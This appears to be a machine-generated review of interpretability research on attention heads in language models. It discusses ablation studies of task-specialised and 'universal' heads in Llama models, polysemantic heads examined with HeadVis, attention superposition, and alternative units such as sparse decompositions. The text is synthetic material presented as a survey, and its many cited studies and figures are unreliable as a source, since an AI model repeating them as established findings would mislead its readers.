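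Comparing the lists from four search methods helps to identify the more reliable labels. All four lists include L15H13 and L16H21 for GSM8K, and one head each for code (L24H31), swearing (L11H2) and rhyming (L0H29). Most other heads appear on only one or two lists for their task, and appearing on a single list is not enough evidence to call a head specialised.

Bair and colleagues say that the reliable heads are necessary but not sufficient for mathematics, because the model performed poorly when it kept only the heads for a task and lost most of the others. Their lay summary for the conference, which describes five heads as potentially responsible for a model's ability to do mathematics, is therefore too strong. The 8-billion-parameter model still solved 38% of the problems without those five heads, compared with 78.5% with them.

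They also conclude that larger models have more specialised heads, because removing five heads reduces their accuracy more. This depends on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or as a share of baseline accuracy. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 23 points in the Llama model with 1 billion parameters and by 41 points in both the 3 and 8 billion parameter models. As a share of baseline accuracy, the drop shrinks as the models get larger, from 69% to 62% to 52%. Five heads are also a larger fraction of the heads in a small model.

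### Universal heads and multiple-choice heads

The search sometimes returned the same heads for many tasks, and Bair and colleagues report these universal heads separately. In Llama-3.1-8B they found three, all in the first two layers. The table gives the fall in percentage points after removing each one alone.

| Tasks | Without L0H31 | Without L1H29 | Without L1H31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.8 | 81.3 | 81.2 |
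| Code | 47.0 | 63.4 | 40.9 |
| Swearing and rhyming | 6.7 | −0.3 | 8.0 |
| General tests | 13.2 | 37.9 | 25.8 |

Removing L1H29 reduces performance on mathematics and code almost to zero. The model often repeats one sentence of its reasoning, and on MBPP it writes a function that tests for prime numbers whatever the question. Bair and colleagues suggest that such heads support basic functions needed for coherent language. But "universal" is a loose description, because removing L1H29 has almost no effect on swearing or rhyming, and removing L1H31 lowers the score by 48 points on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, but by only 0.2 on MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

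Zero ablation may exaggerate the importance of some of these heads. L0H31 attends almost entirely to the first token, and in what they describe as a preliminary analysis, Bair and colleagues suggest that it may help later heads use that token as a default. If so, setting its output to zero could disrupt heads throughout the model, whereas mean ablation would leave this constant signal in place. Bair and colleagues got similar results with both methods for the mathematics heads, but their results for universal heads use zero ablation.

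A more serious problem for the claim of specialisation is that they removed universal heads from the lists before measuring specificity. If L1H29 had stayed on the mathematics list, scores on general tests would probably have fallen by nearer 38 points than 1. They answer that the search selects heads only for damage to one task, not for sparing the others, yet most of the heads it finds are specific. That is a reasonable defence, because the filter excludes only three of the model's 1,024 heads and the rest could still have damaged the general tests. The results therefore support a mixture of a few very damaging shared heads and a few specialised ones, with the 1-point loss describing only the specialised heads.

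Smaller models have heads that appear to be specialised for a particular test format. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing L0H14 lowers accuracy on MMLU from 60% to 24%, about the level of guessing. It has a similar effect on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Accuracy on most other tasks hardly changes. Removing L0H16 in the same model or L0H22 in Llama-3.2-1B has similar effects. Bair and colleagues found no such head in Llama-3.1-8B.

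They call these knowledge-based multiple-choice heads, but the heads' effects may have little to do with knowledge. ARC Challenge also consists of multiple-choice science questions, and removing L0H14 did not lower its score, possibly because test software commonly scores MMLU and WMDP by the letter of the answer and ARC by its text. L0H14 would look like a specialist in hazardous biology if the effect table contained only WMDP biology and mathematics, and like a shared head for knowledge if the table contained several exams on different subjects.

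### Damage that spreads across extraction tasks

*Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, presented by Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues at ICML in 2026, found much less separation between tasks. The researchers built eight tasks from the annual reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, each requiring the model to extract a particular kind of fact. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

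One experiment ranked heads for each task by how well they retrieve information relevant to the question, then removed the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight. Within each model, accuracy fell broadly across the tasks, so the heads chosen for one kind of fact were not specialised in it.

Anand and colleagues also compared the models with each other, using the overall damage done by each source task's heads and the overall damage to each target task. Comparing heads by number would have been meaningless because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, as Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*.

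| Comparison between pairs of models | R² |
|---|---|
| Which source tasks have the most damaging heads | 0.02–0.15 |
| Which target tasks suffer most | 0.18–0.59 |

R² is the share of the variation in one model's results that the other model's results can predict. The results therefore matched poorly on which source heads did the most damage, but matched partly on which tasks were fragile. With only eight tasks, the evidence for some of these relationships may be weak. If each comparison used one point per task, R² would have to reach about 0.50 to be significant at the 5% level.

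A patching experiment supports the claim that these heads carry information about the answer. Supplying their normal outputs restored much or nearly all of the log-probability lost to ablation, while supplying outputs from random heads, low-ranked heads or other heads in the same layers did not. If the patched heads were the ones the researchers had removed, some recovery was inevitable, but the comparison with the control heads still shows that the loss came mainly from the chosen heads.

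### Similarity, fragility or method

The results probably differ mainly because Anand and colleagues' tasks are so similar. All eight require the model to find a fact in a financial document, so they are best compared with Bair and colleagues' two mathematics datasets, where the damage also spread between datasets in the 8-billion-parameter model. Bair and colleagues' claim of specialisation concerns the difference between mathematics and general tests, and Anand and colleagues' tasks include no comparable contrast.

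Whether tasks share heads seems to depend on whether they involve the same operation, rather than on their subject or appearance. Reading text in an image looks quite different from finding a phrase in a document, but both involve copying. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) found that removing the heads for either task from Qwen2-VL damaged performance on the other. For instance, removing 20 heads for reading formulas reduced a retrieval score from 0.91 to 0.25. Retrieval tasks can also differ in the heads they use. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) found that head scores for answering questions about a text were much more similar to those for other question-answering tasks than to those for finding citations for a summary.

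Fragility explains why removing heads hurt some extraction tasks more than others, but it does not explain well the small loss on general tests in Bair and colleagues' study. Those tests were not especially robust, since removing a single universal head lowered the general score by up to 38 points. Low baselines can also hide fragility. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), some tasks started at only 13% to 29% accuracy, and on those tasks the effect of removing the chosen heads was harder to distinguish from the effect of removing random heads from the same layers.

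The methods probably widened the difference. Anand and colleagues ranked heads by a retrieval score, which favours heads that perform the same operation in every extraction task. Bair and colleagues ranked them by damage to performance on one task and excluded the universal heads. The number of heads listed also matters, because longer lists overlap more. Removing only the heads absent from another task's list, as in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, would show how much of the spread comes from that overlap.

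One experiment could distinguish between the three explanations. It would include several extraction tasks and several mathematics tasks in the same source-by-target table, use both ranking methods on the same models, remove equal numbers of heads, and report results with and without universal heads. If similarity is the reason, damage should spread within each group of tasks but not between the groups. If fragility is the reason, the same target tasks should show high damage in every row, including the row for layer-matched random heads. If the method is the reason, the pattern should change when the ranking method changes or when universal heads are excluded.

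## Whether a single head is the right unit

A polysemantic head performs several unrelated jobs, and several heads may jointly perform one job. An effect table has one row per head, which makes it natural to give each head one function, but that can be wrong in either case. Both can also put points in misleading places on a plot, even if every effect in the table is accurate.

### One position, several explanations

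In the invented example, the shared head h3 has effects of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.35 on the three tasks. It might copy names from the prompt in all three, or it might copy names in the first, match brackets in the second and join the parts of split words in the third. The table row would be the same either way, but someone editing the model could remove the bracket matching separately only in the second case.

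Splitting one job across several heads has the opposite effect on a plot. Suppose four heads each supply a quarter of a signal that raises performance on task A by 0.40. If their contributions add up, removing any one head lowers performance by only 0.10, so all four points are fairly close to the origin. No other component makes up for the missing head, so this is different from self-repair. Removing all four together would reveal the job, but the researcher would need to know which four to remove.

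A researcher can test whether a shared head performs one operation by looking for a single rule that predicts its behaviour on both tasks and on other text. Copy suppression, for example, is a single operation that explains two behaviours researchers had described separately. Kamath and colleagues found another candidate in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model has to say whether a banana is yellow, "concordance" heads attend from the colour to the fruit if the two match, and "discordance" heads do so if the two don't match. Replacing yellow with red in the input to these heads changed the model's answer from yes to no. The output of just one of these heads, when scaled, was enough to change the answer.

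The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. An effect table with columns for colours and sums might therefore list them as shared, and one operation, checking whether two things fit together, would explain both effects. The evidence is weaker for sums because Kamath and colleagues describe attention patterns and attributions but no intervention. They call their conclusion preliminary.

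### Early evidence of heads with several jobs

In 2023, researchers studied one head in a four-layer model without MLPs. Earlier work had found that the head acted as an induction head at one point in a prompt and attended to the previous few tokens at another. The researchers sorted about 5 million of its attention patterns, from 5,000 training texts, into categories. Attending to previous tokens was the most common behaviour and inactivity the second most common, but many patterns fitted none of the categories.

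They then wrote prompts for three behaviours. At the position where each behaviour should occur, they forced the head to attend only to the first token.

| Behaviour | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 93% | 25% |
| Attending to a line with a larger indentation | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to the previous token | 100% | 80% |

The same change at other positions had little effect. The head therefore mattered for all three behaviours, so a label based on only one would have been incomplete.

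In 2024, another group inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many respond to something recognisable, such as prepositions or web addresses. For each head, they listed the ten features it seemed to write most strongly and judged whether those features were related.

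All ten features were related for 14 heads, and eight more heads had only one or two exceptions. The researchers concluded that over 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks. Counting the eight heads with exceptions as single-purpose would lower this figure to 85%. The figure also depends on what counts as one task. The ten features of one head each promoted words that suited a particular context. The researchers classed this head as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated, but they said it could plausibly be a general "context" head.

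Ablation supported the judgement for one head. Its features suggested that it both copied numbers and completed web links, and removing it raised the loss on both tasks clearly more than removing other heads in its layer did. For most heads, the only evidence was the list of features. A list of ten related features is also weak evidence that a head has a single job, since features for other jobs could be further down the ranking.

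### How HeadVis works

HeadVis, which Luger and colleagues at Anthropic released in May 2026, shows how a head behaves over a broad sample of text. Users start with a scatter plot of heads and choose what the axes and colours represent, such as the layer or the induction score. Heads with extreme values are often worth investigating. But a score can miss related behaviour. The induction score, for example, counts only literal repetition, so it doesn't track heads that match rhymes, translations or family relationships.

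After choosing a head, the user sees texts grouped by how strongly the head attends, and can hover over a token to see where the head attends from it. Another view applies PCA to the head's queries, keys and outputs for pairs of tokens where its output is large. Separate clusters suggest that the head does more than one thing. Luger and colleagues use this view to form hypotheses rather than test them, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention.

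HeadVis can also explain an attention score in terms of learned features, using a method from Kamath and colleagues. If the residual stream is approximately Σ_f a_f v_f at the query position i and Σ_g b_g v_g at the key position j, then

(W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) ≈ Σ_f Σ_g a_f b_g (W_Q v_f) · (W_K v_g),

where v_f and v_g are feature directions, and a_f and b_g are their strengths. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. A similar calculation relates the features that the head reads to those that it writes. The method explains the score for one pair of positions, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, because softmax makes them compete.

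### The line-width head

Earlier research had found that a head in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5 helps calculate the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to a previous one. Using HeadVis, Luger and colleagues saw the same head also attend between the two tokens of a year, such as from "776" to "1", and between the parts of a split word. These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples they saw and formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, so the researchers are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

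An effect table with columns for line breaking and dates could show this as a shared head, although the two tasks have little in common.

Even in this relatively clear case, the attention patterns and feature attributions had not revealed a limit on the head's behaviour. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They propose, but have not done, a more direct test of polysemanticity, which is to build three heads, each with one of the behaviours, and check that together they reproduce the original.

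### The answer-selection head

Kamath and colleagues identified a different head using a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The head attended to the option that the model had internally marked as correct and copied information about that option's letter. However, none of the texts on which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question, so "multiple-choice head" would have been a misleading name. In PCA, its queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud, with no sign of separate functions.

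The attributions suggested that the head had a broader function. In a multiple-choice question, a sentiment task and a dialogue, it attended to content the model had marked as relevant and copied that content when the model was about to mention it. However, each case involved different features, so the head could have had one function or many similar ones.

Luger and colleagues took the feature for "correct answer" and looked for other features that the head's key matrix maps to nearly the same direction. The closest ones also marked relevant content, often outside multiple-choice questions, even though they were almost unrelated to the original feature in the residual stream. In the same test on the line-width head, however, the features closest to one for years were all about years.

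This comparison is the best evidence that the answer-selection head has one general job. Luger and colleagues guess that it does, but aren't fully convinced. They examined only a few examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on every text. "Relevant content" is broad enough to describe several different jobs.

### The same-set suppression head

A third head attended mainly between places, people and teams. Luger and colleagues tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly. From the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others 98% of the time. The researchers call this same-set suppression.

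The head's weights help explain the result, because they reverse the usual association between a country and its cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, the similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for foreign cities.

This rule also explained an example in which "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", attended to the word "a" in a text about Zambia. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of "a", and that information can't be seen from the word alone. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27, so the rule explains the direction of the change better than its size.

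On ordinary text, many of the head's examples fitted the rule poorly, and some had nothing to do with places. Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what the head does with places. A researcher who had tested only the city sentences would probably have been much more confident.

### One job in several heads

Attention superposition is the idea that a layer performs more attention operations than it has heads, by combining heads in different ways. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a one-layer model that solves its task perfectly by combining its two heads. What the model copies from one token depends on other tokens that the copying head doesn't attend to, so neither head explains the result alone. Luger and colleagues suspect something similar happens in large language models, but they know of no confirmed example. They also doubt whether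 existing toy models resemble what real heads do.

There is better evidence for the simpler claim that one operation can involve several heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, without requiring each piece to stay within one head. Each weight matrix W is approximately a sum

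W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ,

where each piece reads one direction (v_c) and writes another (u_c). The training procedure favours pieces of which the model needs only a few on any given text.

In the layer studied most closely, one head looked like an ordinary previous-token head. But other heads in the layer also attended to recent tokens, and the same pair of pieces contributed to this behaviour in several of them. Removing the query piece of this pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect.

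The heads mostly read different information from the tokens they attended to, so together they may have carried more than a single head could. They share one job if that job is to find the previous token, but have several if it is to copy particular information from it. The main previous-token head also attended to punctuation and line breaks through another pair of pieces, so it took part in two behaviours, each of which also involved other heads.

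Luger and colleagues want an example of a behaviour that makes sense only when researchers look at several heads together. The previous-token head doesn't quite fit, because it is easy to recognise on its own. Some operations in Bushnaq and colleagues' model were also fairly local. One that links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it" or "there" was mostly in one head, with a smaller part in another.

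### A model with known computations

In a language model, a head with several jobs is hard to distinguish from one whose single job nobody has understood. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at ICML in 2026, avoids this problem by training small transformers on sequences with several independent hidden factors, like a daily report that combines the weather in two unconnected cities. Because the researchers know how the sequences are generated, they can calculate how the model should update its prediction for each factor.

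*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that such models store the factors separately, each in roughly two dimensions of the residual stream at right angles to those of the others. One might therefore expect each factor to have its own head or group of heads.

The ICML study found that this need not happen. A head could specialise in one factor, combine with others to update it, or contribute to several factors at once. The reason is that the correct prediction depends only on the sum of the heads' contributions. In this invented example, two heads have to contribute a total of 1 to each of two factors:

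| Arrangement | Head 1 on A | Head 2 on A | Head 1 on B | Head 2 on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Divided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixed | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three arrangements give the same total, but the heads would look different in a plot of these contributions. The first arrangement would appear to have two specialists, the second two shared heads, and the third one shared head and one head that opposes A but helps B.

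The arrangement that appears depends on the number of heads, the course of training and how a factor's past values influence its future ones. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025) helps explain the last of these. If the influence of earlier tokens alternates between positive and negative with distance, the model can reproduce this by adding the outputs of several heads. A single head can't easily do so, because its attention weights can't be negative.

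To recover the computation, the ICML study combines where the heads attend with what they write for each factor. A simplified version of such a measure is

E_k(i, j) = Σ_h g_hk A^h_ij,

where A^h_ij is the attention of head h from position i to position j, and g_hk is how strongly it writes information about factor k. This total can match the theoretical prediction even if none of the individual attention patterns is interpretable.

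The study shows that independent computations can share heads even when the model represents them separately, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models, whose tasks are less independent.

### The case for and against heads

The main argument for studying heads is that removing them can have selective effects, as removing the five mathematics heads did in Llama-3.1-8B. Heads also seem to separate tasks better than MLP blocks do. In the larger circuits that Li and Subramani compared, most of the heads were among the components that differed between tasks.

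Some labels also hold across different inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared copying circuits for several groups of inputs. These circuits shared all the induction heads in Pythia-1b and seven of the eight in Pythia-410m. A head can also have one main job among several. Defenders of the term "induction head" argue that most such heads are at least primarily induction heads.

Critics argue that the boundaries between heads are set by the model's architecture, and that training need not produce computations that fit within them. Finding that removing heads harms only one task doesn't refute this. Removing the line-width head could harm only line breaking in a table of tasks because no task in the table involved years or split words. If removing five heads harms only mathematics, the set is important for mathematics, but the calculation may be divided among them in a way that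 studying any one head wouldn't reveal.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A head is a usable unit for pruning or for disabling an ability if removing it has no serious side effects across a wide range of tests, but it is a less reliable unit for explaining how the model produces an answer. Quirke (2026) argues in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* that a head can fail a test of whether its role transfers even when removing it damages a behaviour, its output encodes relevant information, and restoring that output repairs the damage.

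### Alternatives to heads

Most proposed replacements divide attention into features that are simpler than heads. Luger and colleagues discuss three:

| Method | Where the attention pattern comes from |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on attention output | The original heads, since the method only analyses their results |
| Multi-token transcoder | Combinations of the original heads' patterns |
| Low-rank sparse attention | New patterns learned by the method, each used by a group of features |

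In all three, each feature writes in only one direction. This could split a polysemantic head's jobs into separate features if the jobs write in different directions, and capture a job spread across several heads in a single feature if the heads' combined output points in one direction.

The same restriction is a problem for operations that need many directions. An induction head, for example, has to promote "sat" after attending to "sat" and "mat" after attending to "mat". These methods would split that single rule into many features. This also complicates the inspection of GPT-2 small, because a head with ten features might still perform one operation, and researchers would have to recognise what the features have in common.

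Another limit, according to Luger and colleagues, is that the part of these methods that determines where to attend remains as complex as in an ordinary head. They think many natural units of attention might need two to six directions, and some might need nearly as many as a whole head. The answer-selection head could be one of these larger units, in which case finding the right unit would not necessarily make it easy to understand. They suggest trying the methods first on a few early heads whose behaviour is already fairly clear.

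Another approach is to divide the head's weights. *Beyond Components*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, separates each head into orthogonal directions and reports independent computations within single heads, including on the name task. But these directions need not match jobs one to one. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) argues that a head can combine a few directions to recognise more concepts than it has directions.

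Bushnaq and colleagues' pieces have the advantage that they can span several heads, but the researchers have so far tested the method only on fairly small models. Pieces that seem irrelevant can also matter in combination. The researchers searched for combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal would change the model's predictions as much as possible. On a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, the change was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.
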